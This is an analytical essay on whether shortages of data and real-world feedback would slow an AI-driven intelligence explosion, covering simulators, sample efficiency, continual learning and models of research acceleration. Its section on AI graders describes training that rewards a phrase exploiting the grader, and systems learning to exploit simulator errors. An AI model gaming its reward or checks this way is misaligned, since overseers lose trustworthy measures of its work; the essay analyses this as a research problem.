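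Reed argues that an isolated AI, like the planner, could not find out whether customers want an unfamiliar product by collecting better data, because the customers have not yet faced the choice. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks preparing a strategy for a twelve-hour game, but it is useless after about five minutes because the other players do things he had not expected.

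Scattered knowledge and unformed preferences are different problems. An AI company could buy much of the scattered knowledge. Preferences are also partly predictable, since someone who has bought an umbrella every rainy autumn will probably buy another. The argument against simulation is most convincing for new products and for situations where each side reacts to the other, such as price wars. Even there, the best human entrepreneur does not know whether a new product will sell either, so an AI could surpass her without knowing. But it could not do so by practising against a simulator that was always right, as AlphaZero did to surpass chess players.

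### AI graders and Goodhart's law

An AI grader scores work that no program can check, such as an essay or a business plan. It usually learns what is good from human ratings or from written criteria, and it inherits their mistakes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the economist Charles Goodhart's original statement that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and distinguishes several ways in which this happens.

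The mildest problem is that choosing the plan with the highest score partly selects for luck. If half the variation in a grader's scores comes from quality and half from random error, a plan that scores four points above average will typically be only two points better in quality. The score exaggerates progress, but the chosen plan is still better than average.

Exploitation of the grader, whether deliberate or accidental, is worse. Suppose one business plan in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the grader award full marks regardless of the plan. A researcher who checks 50 plans by hand will almost certainly miss it. A training run with a million attempts will reward the phrase about a hundred times, so the model will use it more and more often. Even if the grader agreed closely with human experts before training, it may become much less reliable as training changes what the model writes.

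### Can a sealed laboratory tell whether it is improving?

Reed also objects that a laboratory with no access to a skill would see only the scores on its own test of that skill. He asks how Claude 8 would know whether its new algorithm had made Claude 9 better at becoming president if it had only a test of becoming president.

Davidson replies in the Forethought essay that it is easier to construct hard challenges and verify the answers than to solve them, and that human experts already build environments that train models beyond human level. This is a good reply for mathematics and much of software. It helps less with a presidential campaign, because although counting votes is much easier than winning them, the votes can't be counted until an election has been held.

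Developers can also correct a simulator with a few real observations. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time in simulation but only 70% in reality, about 25 real trials give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a robot arm can complete those in an afternoon. If the simulator overestimates the success rate by only one percentage point, detecting the error takes about 7,000 trials, although an error that small often doesn't matter. After developers fix the simulator and retrain the robot on it, the robot may exploit a different error, so they need new real trials after each round of training.

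Small samples are least helpful for rare failures that nobody has thought of. Lee gives the example of fuel sloshing in a rocket's tank and pushing the rocket off course. An engineer who knew about this risk would include it in the simulator, but would probably also design the tank to prevent it. An engineer who didn't know might launch several rockets successfully before losing one.

Davidson also points out that digital work already includes many messy problems. He suggests testing new learning methods on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and convoluted government computer systems. Success at all of these would show that a method can handle more than tidy problems, but it would not supply the facts about any particular workplace. In Davidson's scenario, though, AI companies keep access to a few real-world tasks during the software intelligence explosion, so they are better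 placed than Reed's isolated laboratory. Herbie Bradley's objection to treating an AI laboratory as a closed box therefore raises the practical questions of how much of the world the laboratory can simulate and how much real-world contact it needs to keep the simulation accurate.

### Deciding whether a skill can be simulated

The answer differs from skill to skill, and a forecaster can work it out for one skill at a time:

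1. Define success outside the simulator, and identify who or what decides whether it has happened.
2. Find out whether the simulator's version of success comes from exact rules, measurements, recordings or guesses.
3. Run several systems in both the simulator and the real setting, and see whether the better ones are the same in both.
4. Train a system hard against the simulator and compare again. If the simulated score has risen and the real one has not, the system has learned to exploit errors.
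5. Estimate how many real trials these comparisons need and how long each one takes.

Theorem proving is an easy case for replacing real-world feedback, because Lean's check of a proof is the real test of success. The main loophole is in translating the problem into Lean. If someone accidentally writes a condition that no number can meet, any statement about all the numbers that meet it is trivially true, and a system searching for proofs will quickly find this. A mathematician can usually catch such mistakes by reading the statement, which may be short even when the proof is enormous. Lean doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving, so if choosing theorems counts as part of the skill, that part needs another source of feedback.

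In warehouse robotics, a pick succeeds if the right item reaches the right box undamaged. Simulators can model rigid boxes fairly well but are less reliable for soft bags, slippery packaging and tangled cables. A developer could do most of the training in simulation and then test the robot on real shelves. If the standard is at most one failure in 1,000 picks, about 3,000 consecutive successes would give 95% confidence that the robot meets it. At 500 picks an hour, that takes six hours. Most present robots are far from that standard, but the real trials are short enough to repeat after every round of training.

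Running a restaurant takes several skills, and some are easier to simulate than others. Software can simulate staff rotas, stock levels and cash flow quite well from past records. Simulated diners are much less trustworthy, especially if they learned from online reviews and menus. An AI that optimised for their approval might end up writing elaborate descriptions instead of improving the food, because simulated diners can't taste it. Serving ten new dishes to real customers would expose this within a week, and a chain with 500 branches could test hundreds of dishes at once. But it takes months to observe whether customers keep coming back after the novelty has worn off, and adding branches doesn't shorten that wait. If the AI's simulator overstates the chance that a new restaurant will survive its first two years by 20 percentage points, detecting the error could take 25 restaurants and two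 years.

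## Estimating how much feedback a better learning algorithm would need

Slow real-world trials would matter much less if an AI system could learn a trade from as few trials as a person needs. Tom Davidson expects automated researchers to build such a system. In the Forethought essay of September 2026, he accepts that a network trained in one field usually does badly in another, but argues that the same training procedure will usually work in both. The researchers in the data centre would therefore only need to find an algorithm that learns as much from each example as a person does. AI companies could then give it examples of each job, such as cooking, negotiating or performing surgery.

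### Do learning algorithms transfer?

As evidence, Davidson cites several learning algorithms that have worked well outside the fields they were developed for. DeepMind used AlphaZero's procedure for more than one board game. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was developed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. His most striking example is human learning, which evolution shaped while our ancestors were hunting on the savanna, without selecting for other uses, and which people now use for string theory. He adds the condition that the algorithm should not look highly specialised to its original field.

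The first two examples support Davidson's argument less than they seem to. AlphaZero's procedure works for games with exact rules and no hidden information. It would need substantial changes for poker, and it is no use for negotiation. The Transformer did move from text to images, but when Google researchers tried it on images in 2020, older image networks outperformed it if both were trained on about a million pictures. The Transformer did better only with far larger datasets. Its ability to make good use of a huge amount of data carried over to images, but Davidson's argument depends on sample efficiency carrying over.

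The human example is subject to a selection effect. People invented accountancy and string theory, and they kept the parts that people could learn. Nobody has a list of the useful jobs that a human brain could never master, so the range of things people have learned is weaker evidence that human learning is general than it seems. This matters less for the forecast than for the philosophical question, because an AI system has to learn the jobs people do, and textbooks for those jobs already exist. But the textbooks will help most if the system learns somewhat like people do.

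I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would presumably have no trouble with any of this, but an algorithm that automated researchers find in their first year might struggle. An algorithm good at dozens of very different digital tasks would probably also learn most other jobs, but it is much less certain that it would learn them from as little data.

### Four routes to a more efficient learner

Davidson thinks AI will probably match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion, and he gives four ways this could happen, which can be combined.

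The most direct approach is a better way to train networks from scratch. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) show that existing methods leave some room for improvement. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Dwarkesh Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood, but put no limit on computing power. With ordinary training, larger networks and more passes through the text eventually made predictions worse, because the networks were memorising the text. Penalising large parameters up to 30 times more heavily than usual stopped this. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each network picks up different patterns.

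They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. The estimate extrapolates to an infinite number of infinitely large networks, but a single small network trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. A fivefold reduction in the text needed is encouraging given that the changes were fairly simple, but it would take nearly seven such reductions in a row to close a 50,000-fold gap, the low end of the range that Patel's figures imply.

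Other evidence also suggests that training wastes information. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang et al. (2026) let a model look things up in its own training data while it answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This helped about as much as training with five times the computing power, even though the model had already been trained on the same data.

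Davidson's next route is in-context learning. He expects it would have to use "neuralese", meaning the model would carry forward internal numerical states instead of words. The parameters would stay fixed and encode a way of learning, while the internal states would hold what the model had learned on the job. He considers this likely to work, though according to a footnote in the Forethought essay, it might take changes as large as the introduction of the Transformer.

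Synthetic data is another way to reduce how much real data a job requires. A system that could generate a thousand useful variations from ten real insurance claims would need only those ten. Some researchers also train networks on artificial patterns before training them on language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites reports that this lowers perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 8.6%. That gain is small compared with the gap between models and people in how much data they need to learn.

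If all this failed, automated researchers could search for an entirely different kind of learning system. Davidson is surely right that large numbers of them could try many ideas at once, but we have no track record for estimating how long the search would take.

### Is a person a fair comparison?

The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent about 90,000 waking hours learning to judge distances, follow moving objects and guess what other people are about to do. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn all of this from its driving data. It would be fairer to compare the teenager's lessons with what a trained model needs to learn one more skill. O'Neill makes this kind of argument in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, saying the figure measures "the wrong loop".

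The gap is smaller on this comparison, but it remains. Patel points out in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. The hardware is therefore good enough for a lot of useful work, but no system yet learns to use it as fast as a person does.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that people can also look for the information they lack and get corrections for their own mistakes, whereas pretraining uses text that others wrote for other purposes. A developer could close part of the gap by letting models practise and ask questions, but someone or something would have to answer, so the models would need less data but more useful feedback.

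The harder objection is that evolution did some of the learning in advance. The size of the human genome limits how much it could have done. The genome has about three billion letters, and each carries two bits because there are four possible letters, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. A network with a trillion parameters takes up more than a thousand times as much space, even at one byte per parameter. Evolution must therefore have stored mostly a way of learning, along with some useful instincts, such as a baby's interest in faces, rather than anything like the contents of the internet.

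That supports Davidson's view, because it means that a fairly compact program for efficient learning exists. But evolution found the program through hundreds of millions of years of animals living and dying in the real world. Even a compact program can take an enormous amount of real-world feedback to find.

### Choosing an algorithm in a data centre

Davidson answers that AI companies can search for learning algorithms much more effectively than evolution did. Evolution didn't select human learning for how well it transfers to office work, but a company can aim for transfer, measure it on varied digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and keep trying methods until one transfers well. Companies can also build virtual tasks that resemble real jobs, using what they learn from the internet, paid experts and their own customers.

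Choosing a learning algorithm by its results on digital tasks is risky, because those tasks have things in common that real jobs lack. An algorithm that abandons any method after one failure would do very well at programming tasks where a correct program always passes the tests, because it would never try a wrong program twice. But if it were testing a drug that helps 75% of patients, it would abandon the drug after the first patient a quarter of the time. A laboratory that tested algorithms only on programming might well choose this one over an algorithm that gives each method several attempts.

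A laboratory that anticipated this problem could easily fix it by making some correct programs fail at random. It could also delay results, make some mistakes permanent and add opponents who adapt. Success on digital tasks that include these difficulties should predict success on physical tasks fairly well. Social tasks are harder to imitate, for the same reason that simulated customers are unreliable. Designers can include only the difficulties they know about.

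A few real jobs would help to reveal the others. If an algorithm learned 30 randomly chosen jobs without a failure, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that it would fail at fewer than one job in ten, since

0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04

Choosing the jobs at random is difficult because a laboratory in a hurry will choose ones that give quick results. An algorithm that learns to answer customers' emails in a week may still be bad at surgery. Reed doubts that researchers could tell which of two algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems, and this doubt is therefore most serious for jobs where feedback is slow. For office work, a company with a few thousand cooperative customers could probably find out within months which algorithm was better.

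Researchers could test part of Davidson's argument now. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after deployment. If they do, the expensive, piecemeal training that Patel criticises may be teaching models how to learn.

### How much past progress came from better data?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from what people usually call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, "through better algorithms or data". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how researchers estimate it. They combine many benchmarks into one capability score, work out how much of the score training compute explains, and attribute the rest to the quality of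 the model's "algorithms". The name is misleading because better training data would count just as much as a better way of learning from it.

Beren Millidge thinks most algorithmic progress has come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Qwen3, a Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2. He says the two have practically identical designs, but Qwen3 is far better because its developers trained it on data aimed at the skills people test. He likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled her for one exam since birth. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the idea by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

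Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Upgrading both together gave a gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year, compared with the 44-fold gain suggested by multiplying the two factors. Forecasters who multiply separately measured gains can therefore greatly overestimate the total.

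The experiment used very small models. Large ones may benefit less from carefully filtered data, and some improvements in design mainly made it possible to train large models at all. These are good reasons to think that better designs account for more of the progress at the frontier than they did in this experiment. The podcast's article contrasts its result with an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that software efficiency triples each year, but the 95% confidence interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 64 times, is so wide that it is compatible with almost any view.

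*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers reversed individual improvements in small models and found that together these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as computing power grows. The biggest was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to Transformers. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and they extrapolate that it was 77-fold with the computing power of 2017.

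Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data selection at threefold or less, but call that figure highly uncertain. It is hard to compare with the podcast's factor of 12, because their figure is based on how well models predict text and the podcast's is based on exam scores. Filtering a dataset towards exam-like material can raise exam scores a lot without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

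Forecasts depend heavily on this split. Aschenbrenner's scenario fits ten years of algorithmic gains into one. At three times a year, ten years of gains come to a factor of about 59,000. At 1.24 times a year, the podcast's figure for designs alone, they come to about nine. The low figure is probably too pessimistic, since automated researchers could also improve datasets and might have better ideas than people have published. But improving a dataset usually means choosing the best parts of a large collection, which helps little with a job nobody has recorded.

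Both figures measure savings in computing power, which need not save any data. Gundlach and colleagues' second large improvement came from discovering that developers had been making their networks too big and training them on too little text. Correcting this saved computing power by using *more* data for a network of a given size. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) says it is unclear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Davidson agrees, and is therefore unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people.

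### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel's (2025) main complaint about current models is that they don't improve with experience. He asks readers to imagine a saxophone lesson in which each student plays once and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher then writes instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way. He finds that a model can pick up his writing style during a session but has to start again in the next one.

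The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works. The trouble is that a network stores all its skills in the same parameters. If a developer trains it only on tax law, the training changes the parameters in whatever direction improves its answers about tax, and nothing stops those changes from ruining its Portuguese. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes several ways around it:

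- Developers mix old training data with the new, so that the model keeps practising what it already knows.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. A layer's table of numbers *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, *W* has 16.8 million entries, while thin tables eight entries wide have about 65,000 between them.
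- Retrieval stores notes outside the model and looks them up when they are relevant.
- Long context windows, some of which hold one or two million tokens, let the model keep more of its recent experience in view.

LoRA works for small adjustments but not for large new skills. Written notes can't replace practice, just as a student can't learn the saxophone only by reading about other students' mistakes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that changes to the Transformer since 2019 have made long context windows much more efficient to run, but a window still fills up eventually.

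More ambitious designs change the network so that part of it can keep learning. Google's Titans adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters when it receives unexpected input. In Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard Transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, against an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google tested its memory, not whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

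Two results are more encouraging. First, Kim and colleagues also taught an existing model more mathematics. By repeating the material and averaging several models, they did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. Second, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning as well as its notes. This supports Patel's point about notes and suggests that a richer memory could fix much of the problem without changing the parameters, although the games are much shorter than a job that lasts for years.

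Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years and would arrive in stages, with early versions working only partly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which Patel wrote after Anthropic released Mythos in June 2026, still describes continual learning as a future development.

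### Pooling the experience of many copies

Patel expects what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" once a model can learn on the job. Copies of the model would work throughout the economy, each learning its own job, and would pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks this AI could become functionally superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved the algorithm again. Patel's explosion consists of real-world learning, most of which comes after the explosion in Davidson's scenario.

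Patel's objection to his own idea is that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. He suspects that the gains would follow a power law. Suppose that errors fall in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.3</sup>, where *n* is the number of copies and the exponent is invented for illustration. A thousand copies would then make about an eighth as many errors as one copy. Cutting errors to an eighth of that level would take a million copies.

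A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that many jobs have a long tail of unusual situations, so even very late copies could see something new. For example, if an important situation comes up once in 100,000 weeks of work, a person with a 40-year career has about a 2% chance of seeing it. If a thousand copies work for a year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will see it, and a million copies would see it about 500 times in that year. The extra copies would mostly improve the handling of rare cases, with little effect on ordinary ones.

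Diminishing returns are therefore a weak objection to the claim that pooled experience could surpass any individual's, because that might happen long before the millionth copy's experience is added. They are a better objection to the idea that progress would keep accelerating. A more immediate problem is that nobody yet has a good way to pool the experience. Patel acknowledges that merging changes from many users into one model may be harder than updating the model for a single user, and that some users might deliberately teach it something harmful. He mentions Millidge's suggestion that specialised copies could be put to work and developers could then train a central model on everything the copies had learned.

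Giving each customer a personal version of a model might also be expensive. Chips run a model efficiently only when they handle thousands of requests at once, so Patel estimates that a version used by one customer could cost over a hundred times as much to run as a shared one. Large companies would probably get models that learn their business long before small companies did.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect AI in general to move this way. Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Sutton presented in a talk published as Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), predicts a shift from learning on human data to learning from an AI system's own interactions. Such a system would act over long periods instead of in short conversations, and its rewards would come from what happened in its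 environment, not from a person's opinion of its plan. A fitness adviser, for example, would earn a reward when a client's resting heart rate fell. On this view, a better algorithm makes real-world feedback more valuable but still needs it, and the adviser would still have to wait months for the heart rate to change.

### The data needed for one job

Suppose, for illustration, that today's best algorithm needs a million past cases to learn to assess storm damage for an insurer as well as a professional does. An algorithm *E* times as sample-efficient would need 1,000,000/*E* cases. A tenfold improvement would reduce the number to 100,000, and a thousandfold improvement would reduce it to 1,000, which is as many as a new human assessor might see in her first two years.

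The insurer may also have cases of a related kind, such as fire damage. If each is worth a fraction *r* of a storm case, the system has

*E* × (storm cases + *r* × related cases) / 1,000,000

of the experience it needs. The table shows this share for three insurers, with *r* set at 1%.

| What the insurer has | Today's algorithm | Ten times as efficient | A thousand times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
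| 50,000 storm cases | 5% | 50% | Fifty times enough |
| 50,000 fire cases | 0.05% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Nothing relevant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is Reed's third premise, and it would stay at zero even with David Rein's ideal algorithm. The system could still read and do arithmetic, but it would have no skill specific to the job. In the middle row, fire cases barely help today's algorithm, but they take the best one halfway. Reed's premise therefore covers fewer jobs than he suggests, because most jobs at least slightly resemble something on record.

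The amount of information in the data also limits how efficient a learning algorithm can be. A new algorithm can be a thousand times as efficient as an old one only if the old one wasted at least 99.9% of the information in its data. A language model trained on web text may waste that much. In the drug trial with 3,100 participants, the statistical analysis already uses nearly all the information about the drug that the patients' recoveries contain, so no learning algorithm could answer the same question with three participants.

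## Modelling whether data needs slow or stop automated AI research

Davidson's argument relies on automated researchers finding the more efficient learning algorithm, but those researchers are AI systems that need feedback too. If AI gets good only at what it can practise, a lack of practice could slow the research, or stop it before anyone finds the algorithm. Reed told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion because AI needs data to master researching new models.

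### Where AI research has good feedback

Davidson's case is strongest for AI research, because AI systems can practise by doing real AI research inside a data centre. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that companies will automate software research before chip design or chip manufacturing, partly for this reason. AI laboratories can generate the training data themselves and observe every step of their own work. Chip design depends more on specialised knowledge that engineers at other companies teach apprentices, and its experiments take place in the physical world.

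Many results also come back quickly. If a programmer claims that a change makes training 5% faster, a colleague with a few chips can check it the same day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% on experiments, so a large laboratory already produces many measured attempts at AI research. The paper also reports that, in developers' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

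Other parts of the work have much worse feedback, such as research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Davidson says that there is plenty of data on code but far less that demonstrates taste, and a laboratory may need months to learn whether it chose a good direction. There is some evidence that models are improving, though. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time.

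Large training runs take about three months each, so a researcher who learned only from full-scale runs, one at a time, would get results about four times a year. Laboratories get faster feedback by testing ideas on small models, but this works only if results on small models predict results on large ones.

A new paradigm is harder still, because there are no earlier successes to learn from. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody came to try training GPT-3 by optimising a narrow score. He described real research as exploring data, building intuitions and taking risks on large training runs. His team made what he calls "a lucky find" when a small synthetic dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics.

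One reader replied that AI 2027 already allows for this. The scenario assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from AI that does all the coding to AI that does all the research. Lambert may think it would take ten or twenty years, but then he disagrees about how long it would take, not about whether the acceleration can happen. He also predicted that AI progress would not obviously accelerate, and the 2026 evidence from Anthropic counts against that prediction.

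### When the acceleration starts

Davidson starts the acceleration at AI-human parity, which he adapted from a test by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. Cotra asks whether a company would choose to fire its AIs or its people. Davidson changed the test because a company might keep people for their judgement about when to pause, even if they were worse at research. He compares how long the AIs and the people, each working alone, would need to make as much progress as was made in an average year from 2020 to 2025.

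The Forethought essay estimates in a footnote how fast research would go if people and AIs worked together at parity. AIs could carry out the work while people set priorities, so the company might have ten times as much cognitive labour as before. If such labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (10<sup>0.5</sup>). The overall pace of AI progress would only about double, because it also depends on the growth of computing power, which AI would not yet have accelerated.

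Davidson accepts that data shortages might significantly delay parity. His claim that they will not stop the acceleration applies only after parity.

### A model of the acceleration

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a company's AIs can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let *X* be the total research effort that has gone into the software so far. The simplest model makes two assumptions, where *k* is a constant:

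*S* = *X*<sup>*r*</sup>

d*X*/d*t* = *kS*

The number *r* measures the returns to research effort. Each doubling of total effort produces *r* doublings of the software level. The second equation completes a feedback loop, because AIs that run on better software add effort faster.

To double *S*, the company has to multiply its total effort by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. The next doubling then needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the last one, because the easier improvements have gone. But the company now has twice as much effort available each month. Each doubling therefore takes

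2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

The table covers ten doublings, which together improve the software about a thousandfold. The inputs are illustrative. I chose four months for the first doubling only because it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

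| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.2, every step 50% longer | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.5 months | 3.8 months | 25 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.4 months | 2.1 months | 21 years |
| All ten | 25 months | 38 months | 57 years |

An obstacle that makes every step 50% longer adds 13 months and progress still accelerates, whereas one that halves *r* adds 55 years, even though the first doubling takes no longer than before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which higher baseline productivity speeds up research but doesn't change whether research amplifies itself.

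Nobody knows *r* well. The Forethought paper on intelligence explosions cites Davidson and Tom Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. If the first doubling takes four months, the same ten doublings could take anywhere from 10 months to 6,000 years across that range of *r*. The model is therefore nearly useless for predicting a date, but it is useful for identifying which obstacles matter.

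It also leaves out the time needed to train each new system. At *r* = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes less than half as long as a present-day training run. To progress that fast, companies would have to shorten their training runs or rely on improvements that don't need a new run, such as fine-tuning.

### Data problems that lengthen every step

Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data developers can easily get from experts or things people have built. A recording of a leading researcher designing an experiment is roughly at the ceiling, and a good undergraduate's attempt is below it. Developers have so far improved their data by moving it towards the ceiling, for example by filtering out bad web pages and hiring better experts. To go beyond the ceiling, AIs would have to construct better examples than any that exist. They could do this by thinking for a long time about each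 one, but that takes scarce computing power.

He expects this to slow progress without preventing acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the ceiling, the first step might take six months and the second a month and a half. Both steps take 50% longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

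This works only if the handicap stays about the same. Davidson thinks it will, because no step beyond the ceiling can draw on better human data. That is plausible, but the handicap could still grow. Good examples for a slightly superhuman researcher might take an hour of computation each, and those for its successor might take a week. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by more than about 12% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration.

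Davidson also considers the possibility that data becomes gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already include that growing difficulty, so progress beyond the ceiling would be easier than the trend suggests, and *r* would be higher. He thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, because making data from scratch is so different from extracting what people already know.

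The other problem is what he calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned how Transformers work from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, as well as the original paper. When an AI system invents something equally important, its own write-up will be the only source, and a learner with poor sample efficiency gets little from a single paper. A company could therefore reach parity, adopt its AIs' inventions and find that the AIs have fallen below human level at working with those inventions.

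The AIs could write many varied examples of each new method, although training on AI-written text often works less well than training on human text. The company could also reject promising methods that its AIs understand poorly, but it would then explore fewer ideas. Either way, research slows down. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI can master a method from a few papers. He also credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI should eventually learn new paradigms faster than people do, since thousands of copies can practise at the same time.

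This is partly circular, because the tax ends when researchers find a more sample-efficient way to learn, and finding one will probably require new methods, which the tax makes harder to use. Human researchers could help at first, since Davidson does not expect them to become obsolete until fairly deep into the explosion. A company that had already dismissed them would be worse off.

Davidson would be surprised if the two effects together made the explosion take more than twice as long. Developers can already build tasks that train models beyond human level, and there are several promising ways to deal with the paradigm tax. He also notes that data in many areas has been approaching the human-quality ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, which he thinks is plausible, the ceiling probably has little effect. Doubling the time would turn the table's 25 months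 into 50. The factor of two is a judgement, not a calculation, and covers only effects that do not change *r*.

He does not expect the quantity of data to be a serious problem. Forecasts of the explosion extrapolate improvements in what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power and data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset for many experiments. People disagree about how much of the past improvement came from better data, but that disagreement is about the quality of data rather than the quantity.

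### Gains that need larger models

Some improvements help much more when developers also use more data and computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would not get the full benefit of these improvements. Davidson suggests that progress might be half as fast under these conditions, which would halve *r* from 1.2 to 0.6, as shown in the table. He agrees that this "could very plausibly block" the explosion.

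Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100 and *A* rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If *A* then rises from 100 to a million, nothing happens until the company gets more chips.

Davidson counts this as a compute problem because it follows from holding computing power fixed and would arise however much data the company had. He is right about the cause, and the distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to buy chips or sign contracts for data. But a laboratory cannot train on a thousand times as much data without more computing power, so in practice it meets both limits together. Even if data bottlenecks won't stop the explosion, a closely related bottleneck might, so ruling out the first should not much reassure a reader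 who wants to know how long superintelligence will take.

### When one input cannot replace another

Herbie Bradley objects to the model's structure. He argues that spending on data should be a separate input, alongside labour and computing power. He also argues that these inputs are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of labour to data if data becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour. A bakery cannot replace flour with extra bakers, so its σ for those inputs is close to zero. A removal firm can replace some of its workers with lifting equipment, so its σ is higher.

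Suppose that labour *L* and data *D* start at 1 and matter equally. A standard formula for research output is

(½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*D*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ

which becomes √(*LD*) when σ is 1. The table shows what happens to output if labour grows and data does not.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour grows 100-fold | Labour grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
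| 2 | 30 times the output | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| Close to 0 | No change | No change |

With σ at 0.5, output can at most double, however many AI researchers the company adds. At the start, 1% more labour raises output by 0.5%, but once labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% raises output by only 0.01%. In the simple model, this would appear as an *r* that keeps falling. Research might accelerate for several doublings and then stall, which a constant handicap could not cause.

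David Rein replies that smarter models push *r* up. This is reasonable, because better AI provides better labour as well as more of it. A better researcher chooses more informative experiments and can get further with the same data. If *r* began at 0.9 and rose by 0.05 with each doubling, the next two doublings would each take a little longer than the one before, the third would take the same time, and after that progress would accelerate. Neither side has measured whether intelligence raises *r* faster than scarcity lowers it.

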